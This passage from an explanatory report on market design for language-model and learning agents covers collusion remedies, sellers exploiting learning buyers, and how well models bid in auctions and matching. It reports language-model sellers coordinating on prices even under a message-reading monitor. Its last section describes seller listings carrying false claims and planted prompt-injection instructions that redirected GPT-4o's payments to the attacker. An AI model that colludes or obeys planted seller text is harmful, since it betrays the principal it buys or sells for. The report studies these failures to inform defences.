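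Damages are harder to calculate in a real market. Garra knew the competitive price because the demand formula was part of the experiment, but an auctioneer would have to estimate it from bids that may already be collusive. If the firms are sellers, an estimate too low would punish them for ordinary prices, and one too high would leave some collusion unpunished.

The added competitor charged random prices centred on 1.47, the competitive price for two firms. Adding it lowered the competitive price to 1.38, and the language-model firms charged less than that. Part of the effect is ordinary competition, since the newcomer took some of their customers. Garra's statistical tests compare the two prompts under each remedy, not the remedies with each other, so the ranking of remedies is tentative.

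Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions provide a partial test of this remedy. When they added a third bidder that bid at random between 0 and 1, the two learning agents mostly bid 0.60 or 0.65 in the first-price auction, above the 0.50 that would have been best for them. Adding a third learning agent instead made low prices harder to sustain, but low prices returned when the agents' weight on future earnings rose from 0.99 to 0.999. An extra participant therefore seems more reliable if it doesn't adapt to the others.

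### Classifiers and certified algorithms

Market designers can also try to detect coordination directly. Agrawal and colleagues added a language model that read the sellers' messages after each round and rated them from 1 (no collusion) to 4 (high collusion). Sellers knew about the monitoring and the threat to revoke their licences. A rating of 4 permanently limited every seller's messages to five characters.

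This reduced the average trade price from 90.5 to 86.2. But when the chief executive also demanded high margins, the price was 96.2, about the same as with that demand but no classifier. A principal's instructions can evidently outweigh the threat of punishment. A classifier that reads messages also can't detect the coordination that Fish and colleagues or Lee observed, because their agents sent no messages. A classifier for such cases would have to examine prices, and it might mistake ordinary responses to shared costs for collusion.

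If the market can choose or inspect its participants' algorithms, it can exclude those that are prone to coordinate. Nisan and Zerah define *domination-avoiding* agents as agents that learn to almost never take an action if some other action would have done better in nearly every past round. All mean-based agents qualify, as do agents that minimise regret in the stricter sense that leads to a correlated equilibrium. Ordinary low regret is not enough, because Nisan and Zerah construct regret-minimising sellers that sustain arbitrarily high prices.

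They prove that domination-avoiding agents reach competitive prices in a two-firm market like Fish and colleagues' if the firms are alike. Suppose neither firm ever charges more than 1.93. Whatever the rival charges, a firm then earns more by charging slightly less than 1.93 than by charging 1.93, so both agents learn to avoid 1.93. The same reasoning applies to the highest remaining price, and so on. Similar reasoning rules out prices that are too low. If firms set prices in whole cents, the agents end up within two cents of the competitive price in almost every round.

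The theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to first-price auctions. Losing bids all earn zero, so a higher bid isn't better against every rival bid, and the elimination can't start. A designer of these auctions needs one of the narrower guarantees, such as the results for mean-based agents or the stricter regret condition.

Certification also excludes agents that accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain. Nisan and Zerah regard this as its main limitation, because sufficiently capable agents will have the foresight to make that trade. Language models may be among them. No finite set of tests can establish that an agent meets the definition, because it covers behavior in every possible environment. A platform that supplies its own bidding software can use an algorithm that meets the definition, but an open market can't easily require outside agents to do the same.

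### When a ban would also forbid competition

Some lawmakers want to stop algorithms from exchanging information, even indirectly. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, consider laws passed in California and New York in 2025 and a bill introduced in the US Congress that year. They object that such rules would also forbid algorithms that compete well, because an agent that learns properly from its results will often pick up valuable information about its rivals, whose behavior affects those results.

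For example, suppose an agent chooses one of three actions in each of 100 rounds. Action A earns 0.5 in each of the first 50 rounds and loses 1 in each round after that. Action B loses 1 in each of the first 50 rounds and earns 1 in each round after that. Action C always earns zero. No single action would earn more than zero in total.

An agent that has no regret in the stricter sense, whatever its rivals do, plays A in the first 50 rounds and earns 25. After the change, it can play A for at most 25 more rounds, because if it played A any longer, it would have done better to replace A with C throughout. It must play B in the remaining rounds, so it earns at least 25 in total. It earns more than any fixed action would have because it responds to changing conditions. If those conditions are other agents' moves, its choices contain useful information about them.

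Hartline and colleagues prove that this is sometimes unavoidable when such an agent plays against rivals that adjust gradually, such as multiplicative-weights agents. A rule that banned algorithms from creating or using this kind of information would therefore rule out some agents that are only responding to the market.

The proof relies on specially constructed games, and Hartline and colleagues accept that these may not be typical. In some simple first-price auctions and pricing games, learning agents reach an ordinary equilibrium, where no agent does better than its best fixed action. So the result is an argument against a blanket ban, but it doesn't show that any particular exchange of information is necessary.

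They suggest that regulators instead test pricing data for signs of collusion and give legal protection to algorithms that pass. They also suggest closer scrutiny of suppliers that serve several competitors and of services that pool competitors' sensitive data. A market designer can similarly distinguish pooling bidders' private plans before an auction from publishing the minimum winning bid afterwards. Publishing that bid made the bidders in Banchio and Skrzypacz's first-price auctions compete.

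## Limiting what a seller can extract from a learning buyer

A seller that knows how an agent learns can profit at the expense of the agent's principal without altering the agent's objective or algorithm. The simplest case has one buyer and one seller. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) note in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that a nontrivial fraction of auctions on ad exchanges attract only one bidder. In those auctions, the seller's minimum price determines what the winner pays.

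### A free item that becomes expensive

In an example from Braverman and colleagues, a seller offers an item to the same buyer in every round. The item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds on average, and in the rest it is equally likely to be worth 1/2 or 1. The agent learns the value before it bids, and records what each bid would have earned so far at each value.

Suppose there are 1,200 rounds. A fixed price of 1/4, 1/2 or 1 brings the seller 300 on average, and no other fixed price does better. The seller instead lets the agent bid 0, which gets nothing, or 1, which always gets the item. The item is free for the first 600 rounds and costs 1 after that. A mean-based agent makes whichever bid would have earned it more in past rounds at its current value.

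- At a value of 1, it always buys, since it never pays more than the item is worth.
- At a value of 1/2, buying gains 1/2 per round for 600 rounds and then loses 1/2 per round for 600 rounds. The record stays positive until the end, so the agent keeps buying and finishes with no surplus.
- At a value of 1/4, buying gains 1/4 per round and then loses 3/4 per round. The record reaches zero after round 800, so the agent stops there, also with no surplus.

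The seller collects 200 in rounds 601 to 800, when the agent buys at every value, and another 200 in the last 400 rounds, when it buys half the time. The total of 400 is a third more than the best fixed price would bring.

Like the agent in the first section that kept buying after its value dropped, this agent still has no regret in the ordinary sense. But when its value was 1/2, it would have earned an average of 1/6 per round by copying what it did at a value of 1/4 and stopping after round 800.

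### Taking almost all of the value

With more options on offer, the seller can extract nearly all of the item's value to the buyer. In Braverman and colleagues' construction, a buyer who chooses an option at first gets nothing, later gets the item for free, and finally pays 1 for it. The seller staggers the options so that one becomes free when the previous one starts to cost 1.

Let the free stage last L rounds. At value v, the old option enters its expensive stage with a record of vL. After s more rounds its record is vL − (1 − v)s, while the new option's record has risen to vs. These are equal when s = vL. The agent therefore pays 1 for a share v of each cycle and gets the item free for the rest, so its average price is about v, its full value. (The actual cycles become slightly shorter over time.)

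| Seller's rule, over 1,200 rounds | Revenue | Buyer's surplus | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1/4 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Free, then a price of 1 | 400 | 150 | 550 |
| Staggered options | Nearly 600 | Nearly 0 | Nearly 600 |

The seller needs to know only that the agent is mean-based and how many rounds there will be, because one price schedule works for every distribution of values. The seller has to fix all prices before the first round and stick to them, but the buyer doesn't have to believe that it will, because the agent never reasons about future prices.

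*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to any number of mean-based buyers whose values come independently from the same distribution. The seller now also has to find out which buyer values the item most, so it runs a second-price auction for the first half of each phase. In the second half, it adds a surcharge of twice the gap between the two highest bids. If the two highest values are 10 and 7, the winner pays 7 in the first half and 13 in the second, for an average of 10, its full value. The buyers keep bidding as before because those bids did well in the first half. The seller then reassigns the options to different values and starts a new phase.

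This seller needs to know which values are possible and, for a short set-up period, how likely each one is. Cai and colleagues call their auction fairly impractical and don't recommend it, but it shows that competition between buyers isn't enough to protect them if they all learn this way.

### Capping bids at the current value

Both constructions require agents to consider bids above their values. A cap enforced outside the agent can rule out such bids, but it has to change with the agent's value each round. In an ordinary first-price or second-price auction, the principal loses nothing from this cap, because bidding above value never helps.

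The seller still has an advantage over a capped mean-based agent. In Braverman and colleagues' example, a bid of 1/2 wins every round at a price of 1/2, while a bid of 1/4 wins only after round 400, at a price of 1/4. (The seller lowers each price very slightly to break ties.) For an agent with a value of 1, bidding 1/2 earns 200 in the first 400 rounds. Bidding 1/4 would then earn 1/4 more per round, so its total earnings would take the remaining 800 rounds to catch up. The agent therefore overpays until the end, and the seller's total revenue is 350.

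To see where the extra 50 comes from, let xⱼ be the share of rounds in which the agent wins at value vⱼ, and uⱼ its average surplus at that value. In a truthful auction, a buyer with a higher value vᵢ could pretend to have value vⱼ, so the seller must leave it

uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ)xⱼ + uⱼ.

Against a capped mean-based agent, the seller only has to satisfy

uᵢ ≥ (vᵢ − vⱼ)xⱼ.

When its value is 1, the agent in the example keeps 1/2 per round, but a truthful auction with the same allocation would have to leave it 2/3. The difference of 1/6 per round adds up to the extra 50 over the 300 rounds in which the value is 1.

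The seller's advantage can be much larger than this. For one family of distributions, in which the highest value is H times the lowest, the best fixed price earns 1 per round, the best scheme against a capped agent earns an amount that grows like ln ln H, and welfare grows like ln H. But Braverman and colleagues show that a seller that may treat a higher bid worse than a lower one can again take nearly all the value from a capped agent. A marketplace should therefore require that raising a bid never reduces the chance of winning.

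### Learning rules that remove the advantage

The agent's supplier can also change how the agent learns. Braverman and colleagues add the option "act as I would if my value were v′" for every value v′ below the current one. In the example, an agent with a value of 1/2 would learn that copying its behavior at 1/4 pays better. This puts the missing uⱼ back into the seller's constraint. The seller can then earn at most what the best fixed price would bring, plus an amount that becomes negligible per round as the number of rounds grows.

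A similar rule works with several bidders. If they all use it, the seller can do no better in the long run than to repeat the best single-round auction. An agent using such a rule learns more slowly, because it needs enough experience at each value, including rare ones.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, ask the same question about general two-player games. Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most a player can earn by publicly committing to a fixed strategy, possibly a random one, when the other player responds optimally. In the selling example, this is the revenue from the best fixed price. Under mild conditions, a player can earn about this much per round against any regret-minimising agent. In some games, it can earn more if the agent is mean-based and has three or more actions.

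It can't do so against an agent with low *swap regret*, the stricter kind of regret that leads to correlated equilibria. If rₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in round t, and aₜ is the action the agent took, then

Swap regret = max over π of Σₜ [rₜ(π(aₜ)) − rₜ(aₜ)],

where π replaces each action with another, or leaves it alone, throughout. To see why this protects the agent, group the rounds by the action it took. Within each group, that action must be close to the best response to the opponent's average play, or replacing it would have paid. The opponent therefore earns at most about the Stackelberg value in each group.

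*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves that low swap regret is also necessary for protection across all games. If an agent's swap regret can reach R, there is some game in which an opponent earns R/2 more than its total Stackelberg value. But that game may be unlike any real market, since it gives the opponent 2ᴺ actions when the agent has N. A supplier whose agent bids in only one kind of auction may be protected by a weaker guarantee than low swap regret.

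Low swap regret takes longer to achieve than low ordinary regret. Over T rounds with N possible bids, standard bounds grow as √(T ln N) for ordinary regret and √(TN ln N) for swap regret. With 100 possible bids, a buyer can need about 100 times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee per round.

Mansour and colleagues show that when an agent's value changes privately from round to round, running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each value doesn't always protect the agent. They protect it by treating a whole plan, which assigns a bid to every value, as a single action. Ten bids and five values give 100,000 plans, and both the running time and the regret bound grow with that number.

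*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) largely removes this problem for two-player games. Its version of regret is low when the average joint record of both players' actions could be a mixture of situations in each of which the agent responded well. Keeping this regret low is both necessary and sufficient to protect the agent, and the paper gives an algorithm for doing so whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the game. An opponent's total extra gain is at most on the order of √(dT), where d is the game's dimension and T is the number of rounds, so the gain per round approaches zero as T grows.

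The guarantee requires the agent to see what the opponent did in each round, which in a market means the seller's full pricing rule. If it sees only what each of its own bids would have earned, it needs the more demanding condition from Mansour and colleagues. Auditing is also difficult because calculating this regret from a record of play is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every large case. A marketplace would do better to inspect the algorithm than to infer its regret from logs.

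### Limits on the seller's prices

An open marketplace can restrict its sellers, even though it can't choose its participants' algorithms. Forbidding prices that depend on a buyer's past bids would not stop the schemes above, because they follow schedules fixed in advance.

Such a ban costs the seller little when buyers are patient and plan ahead. Amin and colleagues study a seller that uses a buyer's responses to learn what price to post. A buyer who knows this can reject early offers to get lower prices later. They compare the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from an honest buyer. In the worst case, the shortfall is at least proportional to the sum of the weights the buyer gives to each round. If each round counts 1% less than the one before, that sum never exceeds 100. If the buyer cares equally about all 10,000 rounds, the sum is 10,000, and the seller loses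 a constant share of its revenue however long it learns.

The ban costs the seller more revenue when buyers are impatient and the seller doesn't know their values, because without it the seller could have learned a good price. Amin and colleagues propose a compromise in which the seller tests each price for a while and then holds the best one for the rest of a phase. The buyer's responses while the price is held don't affect later prices, so it has no reason to misrepresent its value during that time. They did not test this rule on mean-based agents, so it may not protect them.

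A more targeted rule would require one posted price per round for all buyers and forbid the seller to raise it. A mean-based agent that can only accept or refuse will buy when its value is at least the average price so far. If the price never rises, the current price is no higher than that average. The seller then earns no more in each round than it would by charging the average as a fixed price, so it can't beat the best fixed price. In the example, this limits revenue to about 300.

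A seller can also learn while only lowering its prices. Amin and colleagues' simplest algorithm starts at the highest possible price and cuts it by a small percentage after each refusal. But the seller couldn't raise the price if costs or demand rose, and patient buyers could hold out for a lower one. The marketplace would also have to stop sellers from restarting the price schedule by relisting the same item as a new product.

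### Auctions for buyers of unknown sophistication

A seller may not know whether a buyer is short-sighted, learning or planning ahead. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2018) designs a single auction for all of these types. The seller accepts any bid and charges the buyer that amount, as long as the buyer's accepted bids average more than 1 − ε times the buyer's average value. A buyer that falls below this level loses its good standing. It must then bid at least the best fixed price to have even a small probability ρ of winning, and a win restores its standing.

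In the running example, the average value is 1/2. With ε at 0.2, the buyer's average bid must be at least 0.4 to maintain good standing. A buyer that plans ahead can bid 0.4 every round and keep 0.1 on average. Without good standing it would earn at most ρ/2 per round, so it prefers to maintain its standing when ρ is about 0.11 or less. The seller then earns about 0.4 per round, compared with 0.25 from the best fixed price.

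A short-sighted buyer bids zero whenever it is in good standing, and so loses that standing. Against such a buyer, the seller is guaranteed only a tenth of the revenue from the best fixed price. An ordinary regret-minimising agent makes the same mistake, because ordinary regret ignores how the buyer's bids affect its later standing. Against these agents, a slightly higher ρ guarantees the seller about a sixth of that revenue. An agent that minimises *policy regret*, which accounts for how the seller would have responded to different bids, learns to maintain its standing.

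These guarantees protect the seller's revenue and may leave principals worse off. The buyer that plans ahead keeps 0.1 per round here, but would keep 0.25 at a fixed price of 1/4. In some rounds it pays 0.4 for an item worth 0.25. Agrawal, Daskalakis and colleagues show that a rule against such rounds can greatly reduce what the seller earns from buyers who plan only a limited number of rounds ahead.

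The auction also depends on past bids, so a marketplace that banned history-dependent prices would have to make an exception for it. No choice of settings works well for the seller against every type of buyer. For some distributions, an auction that lets buyers bid zero and pay nothing can't guarantee both half the best fixed-price revenue from short-sighted buyers and more than three quarters of the full value from buyers who plan ahead.

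## Choosing rules that language-model agents follow correctly

The learning agents described so far improve their bids over many rounds. A language model may instead bid just once, using only its principal's instructions and a description of the rules. A truthful mechanism makes honest bidding the best choice, but the model still has to recognise this.

People often fail to play the best strategy under an auction's rules. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes a 1987 experiment in which people bid for virtual prizes after learning what each prize was worth to them. Some bid in sealed-bid second-price auctions, and others in ascending auctions, where the price rises until one bidder is left. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy in both and leads to the same price, the second-highest value. The ascending auctions produced that price 76% of the time. The sealed-bid auctions did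 so at most 20% of the time, and 30 rounds of practice didn't solve the problem.

### Why a clock is easier than a sealed bid

In an ascending *clock auction*, the price rises in small steps, and at each step every remaining bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last bidder wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last bidder left the auction. A bidder's exit price therefore works like a bid in a second-price auction.

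In 2017, Li proposed an explanation for why people handle the clock better. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at every point where a participant could first depart from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if honest play is obviously dominant for everyone. ("Strategy-proof" is another word for truthful.)

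Suppose an item is worth 40 to a bidder and the clock shows 30. Leaving now brings zero profit. If the bidder stays and plans to leave at 40, it will either win at a price between 30 and 40 or lose and pay nothing, so it can't do worse than by leaving now. Once the price passes 40, leaving still brings zero and staying can't bring a profit. The bidder therefore never has to consider what its rivals might do.

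A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. If a bidder values the item at 40, an honest bid may lose and gain nothing, whereas a bid of 50 might win at a price near zero and gain almost 40. The bidder has to compare the two bids case by case, as in the earlier proof that honest bidding is best, to see that 50 is no better.

*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) offers another explanation. In a clock auction, the bidder only has to compare leaving at the current price with leaving one step later. Zhang cites an experiment in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock apply it. That auction isn't obviously strategy-proof, but it removed about half of the difference in errors between sealed bids and a clock that showed rivals leaving. Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40% of the difference. Deciding step by step, the feature that makes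 a clock obviously strategy-proof, accounted for only 12%, which was not statistically significant. For people, at least, how a market presents its rules may matter more than whether the rules meet Li's definition.

### How language models bid

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; revised September 2026) compares five language models with people in seven kinds of auction. The paper studies the models as inexpensive stand-ins for people, but its results also show how well the models would bid for a principal. In each auction, three copies of the same model bid against each other, instructed to maximise expected profit. The human results are reconstructed from published summaries of earlier experiments.

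To compare formats, Shah and colleagues divide the average error by the average correct bid:

D = 100 × average |b − b*| / average b*,

where b is the agent's bid and b* is the bid that theory recommends. For example, if the correct bids are 20 and 30 and the agent bids 18 and 29, its average error is 1.5, which is 6% of the average correct bid of 25.

| Deviation (%) | People | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku | Gemini Flash | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3-8B |
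|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Clock showing exits, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | Too few bids | No bids | Too few bids |
| Clock hiding exits, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | Too few bids | 1.3 | No bids | Too few bids |
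| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |

With related values, bidders' values tend to be high or low together. With a common value, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate. Shah and colleagues calculate the benchmark differently for common values, so the last two rows can be compared only with each other.

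GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the three large models without extended reasoning, made much larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions. The clock format reduced their errors wherever there were enough bids to tell. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly in sealed-bid auctions with private values. But it made substantial errors with common values, where the bidder with the most optimistic estimate usually wins, so bidders should bid lower to allow for this.

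In second-price auctions, about 92% of people's wrong bids were too high. 81% of GPT-4o's wrong bids and all of Gemini's were too low, while about two thirds of Claude's were too high. An agent that bids too low in a second-price auction never overpays, but it misses worthwhile purchases, and an outside cap on bids can't correct that.

A clock auction can also be hard for an agent to carry out. GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy but failed in every run to complete the step-by-step procedure, so it recorded no clock bids. A market that offers a clock should therefore let an agent submit its exit price once and have ordinary software apply it.

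Shah and colleagues also tested closing rules in a marketplace modelled on eBay, where each bidder sets a maximum and the platform bids up to it automatically. With a fixed closing time, the winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 63% of auctions. When a late bid automatically extended the auction, this fell to 7%. They ran only 30 auctions under each rule, all with GPT-4o, but the difference is large. An extension gives rivals time to respond to a late bid, so it is a simple way to discourage waiting.

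### Descriptions that help and prompts that don't

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) studies language models as agents in their own right. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open model Gemma 3 27B with values between $0 and $49. In sealed-bid second-price auctions, the models bid $2.67 below their values on average. In clock auctions, the gap fell to about $0.50, even though bidders couldn't see when rivals left. These models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, but their mistakes show what to look for when testing a newer agent.

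The models often seemed to use a familiar way of bidding without adjusting it to the payment rule. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. In theory, a bidder facing two others should bid two thirds of its value when the winner pays the highest bid, its full value when the winner pays the second-highest, and twice its value when the winner pays the third-highest.

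Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed-bid format and changed only the text of the prompt:

| Added to the prompt | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| The bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| A description of what happens if you win or lose | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| A request to consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
| A request to think about what rivals will bid | 3.16 | 3.93 |
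| A risk-averse personality | 3.20 | 4.71 |

Explaining the useful fact helped more than asking for more thought. The last result should concern principals, who might well tell an agent to be cautious. These effects may not carry over to other models, since only four were tested.

A designer should judge an agent by its bids, because the agents' explanations were a poor guide to which prompts worked. Bids improved after the first prompt, although none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans mentioning worst cases from 2% to 43% without a clear effect on bids.

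Describing a sealed bid as an exit price on an imaginary clock was also unreliable. In Shah and colleagues' tests, deviation from honest bidding fell from 11.8% to 6.2% for GPT-4o and from 8.1% to 7.1% for Claude, but rose from 5.0% to 9.3% for Gemini, which had bid most honestly under the ordinary description.

### Matching agents to places without payments

Some markets assign jobs or school places without using prices. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had language models represent five applicants competing for five places. They used GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. Each applicant's agent submitted a ranking under one of five rules:

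- *Deferred acceptance*: applicants apply in order of preference, and each place provisionally keeps the applicant with the highest priority so far.
- *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance*: the rule also removes an applicant's claim to a place if that claim blocked someone else and the applicant later lost the place anyway.
- *Boston*: each place accepts applicants immediately and permanently, so a failed first choice can cost an applicant its second.
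- *Random serial dictatorship*: applicants choose in a random order.
- *Top trading cycles*: applicants trade their priorities at different places.

A match is *stable* if no applicant and place would both prefer each other to what they have. It is *efficient*, as the term is used here, if no other match would help one applicant without hurting another.

| Rule | Is honesty always best for applicants? | Honest rankings | Main result |
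|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | Stable in at least 86% of trials in every setting |
| Efficiency-adjusted | No | 87% | Usually efficient in 60–100% of trials |
| Boston | No | Lowest of the five | Lies often won better places |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | Efficient in at least 99% of trials in every setting |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | Usually efficient in 80–100% of trials, but below 50% in some |

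The 95% and 87% figures come from settings in which some lies could benefit the liar under the efficiency-adjusted rule. In a comparable experiment, people were honest about 55% of the time under deferred acceptance and 70% under the efficiency-adjusted rule.

Hoshino and colleagues also let agents negotiate freely for up to 30 rounds, which was generally less dependable than using formal rules. When the experiment paired agents at random, no setting produced stable matches in more than 60% of trials or efficient ones in more than 46%. Negotiation worked better when applicants could choose whom to contact. With GPT-5.2 and one set of preferences, it then produced efficient matches 88% of the time.

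Top trading cycles shows that making honesty the best strategy isn't enough if agents misunderstand the rule. With two sets of preferences, deferred acceptance, the efficiency-adjusted rule and top trading cycles would all have produced efficient matches if agents had reported honestly. But agents lied more often under the last two, so deferred acceptance produced efficient matches more often. GPT-5.2 was also less honest when the same problem was described in terms of jobs rather than schools or nurseries.

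Hoshino and colleagues conclude that markets for language models may need stricter guarantees of truthfulness than markets for people. The Boston results support this, because agents there found lies that got them better outcomes. The efficiency-adjusted results support it less, because agents were more honest than people under that rule and many of their lies left them worse off. A model with its reasoning turned on might find more successful lies.

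In Zhu and colleagues' matching tests, a short explanation again helped. Under deferred acceptance, their agents put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Telling them that a rejection only redirects an application reduced this to 0.2%. Agents still made mistakes in an obviously strategy-proof version with questions about one school at a time, where Claude answered 8.2% of the questions wrongly.

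### Whether simplicity matters for stronger agents

Newer models need less help in simple auctions. In an additional panel that included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5, Zhu and colleagues found that models already bidding almost honestly had little to gain from easier formats. The newer models explained why honest bidding is safe in 45% of their plans, compared with 2.7% for the older ones, according to an automated check. Most of the models in Dube's test also found the best bid in a simple first-price auction.

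Requiring obvious strategy-proofness can also rule out good designs. For a single item, *Impossibilities for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2023) notes that an ascending auction achieves the highest possible welfare. With several items, *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) reports that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism maximises welfare, even if a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. Two separate clock auctions held one after the other fail the formal test, because a bidder that stays in the first might win nothing in either, while one that leaves might get a bargain in the second. But the right choice in each auction is as clear as in a single auction, so a designer would gain little by rejecting this arrangement.

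But some benefits of simple rules don't depend on how well agents reason. An agent may lack information that it can't get by reasoning. Li gives the example of a US government auction that paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights. The software that set the offers had to work out which stations could share a channel without interfering with each other. This is a very hard problem, and most stations couldn't check the software's answers. They only needed to know that their own offer would keep falling and that they could leave at any time.

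Simple rules can also reduce the need to trust the auctioneer. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, an auctioneer that sees bids of 10 and 7 could invent a rival bid of 9 to raise the price from 7 to 9. In a clock auction, the auctioneer doesn't know how high the remaining bidder would go, so pretending a rival is still bidding risks losing the sale. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) cites a proof that, for a single item, the ascending clock is the only revenue-maximising auction that is both truthful and credible, where credible means that the auctioneer can't profit from undetected cheating. Credibility matters most when the platform running the auction has an interest in the price.

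Simple rules may also protect principals who use cheaper agents, since a complicated rule favors those who can afford better ones. This protection has limits, because Llama-3-8B produced too few usable bids in the clock auction to show any benefit.

When strong agents bid on one item with a known private value, the evidence gives little reason to choose a clock auction just because its rule is easier to understand. A rule that makes truthful bidding the best strategy is still valuable because it separates estimating a value from choosing a bid. A language model can estimate the value, and a short program outside the model can bid that amount or leave the clock auction when the price reaches it. This prevents the model from underbidding out of habit or failing to complete the clock procedure, but it doesn't correct a wrong estimate.

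This advice applies to agents that don't learn their bids from past results. If a multiplicative-weights agent learns its exit price by trial and error, a clock auction has the same weakness as a sealed-bid second-price auction, and the earlier case for first-price auctions still holds.

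## Protecting language-model agents from misleading offers

Most of the markets described so far accept only bids, prices or rankings. In other markets, an agent searches for sellers, asks them questions and negotiates in ordinary language. Whatever a seller writes becomes part of the text the agent works from, alongside its principal's instructions. A seller can therefore give the agent false information or change what the agent tries to achieve, for example by planting text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. A payment rule can't prevent such a change, because it takes the agent's objective as given.

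### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to test language-model agents. Assistant agents buy for customers, and service agents sell for restaurants or contractors. An assistant searches a directory, writes to some of the businesses it finds, receives order proposals and pays for one. The customers and businesses are invented, and the larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

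Each customer wants certain items and features, such as a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's gain from a purchase is

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price, F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and V is twice the average price of the requested items. If those items cost $10 on average, V is $20. A restaurant that meets every requirement and charges $9 gives the customer a gain of $11. One that charges $7 but has no outdoor seating gives the customer a loss of $7. Bansal and colleagues add up these gains to get consumer welfare. Unlike the total welfare of an auction, this measure subtracts payments, so it falls when businesses charge more.

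Search quality made a large difference. In the realistic version, the assistant wrote its own queries and received pages of ten businesses, matched by menu. The commercial models did better in this version than a buyer who picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the directory instead supplied the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible consumer welfare.

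Longer lists of search results reduced consumer welfare. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 lowered it by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Bansal and colleagues varied the length of the list rather than the number of participants, though they describe the result as a problem of scale. A marketplace can keep its lists short even as it adds participants.

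### The advantage of the first offer

Assistants usually accepted the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and market, and they rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues reported that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was smaller in some cases. GPT-4.1, for example, chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

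Taking the first offer harms the principal only when a later one would have been better, and sellers soon have more reason to respond quickly than to improve their prices. The bias toward first offers may also explain why long lists reduced welfare, since an assistant with more results is more likely to contact unsuitable businesses, and one of them may reply first.

The order of the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses almost equally often, wherever it appeared in the list. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) found something similar for most of the 28 models he tested on choosing between hotels shown together. Five small models took the first hotel at least 88% of the time, whatever its price and quality. The other 23 responded to differences between the hotels, though a few still heavily favoured the first.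 The models therefore seem better at comparing offers they see together than at waiting for a better one.

An opening offer can also affect the final price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that in negotiations between language models, higher opening prices from sellers generally led to higher final prices, and prices were lower when the buyer opened. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports a stronger effect among agents trading through posted orders. Agents on the side that moved first opened at widely varying prices. Nearly all agents on the other side then opened at their own limit, the worst price they could accept without a loss.

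### Claims, wording and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put misleading text in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards or invented satisfied customers, and others tried to frighten buyers away from competitors. In the most direct attacks, called *prompt injection*, the descriptions contained text that looked like instructions to the buyer's agent.

| Model | Result |
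|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost unaffected by any method |
| GPT-4.1 | Little affected |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little affected, except by the stronger planted instructions in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Planted instructions often redirected all payments to the attacker, and ordinary persuasion also had some effect |
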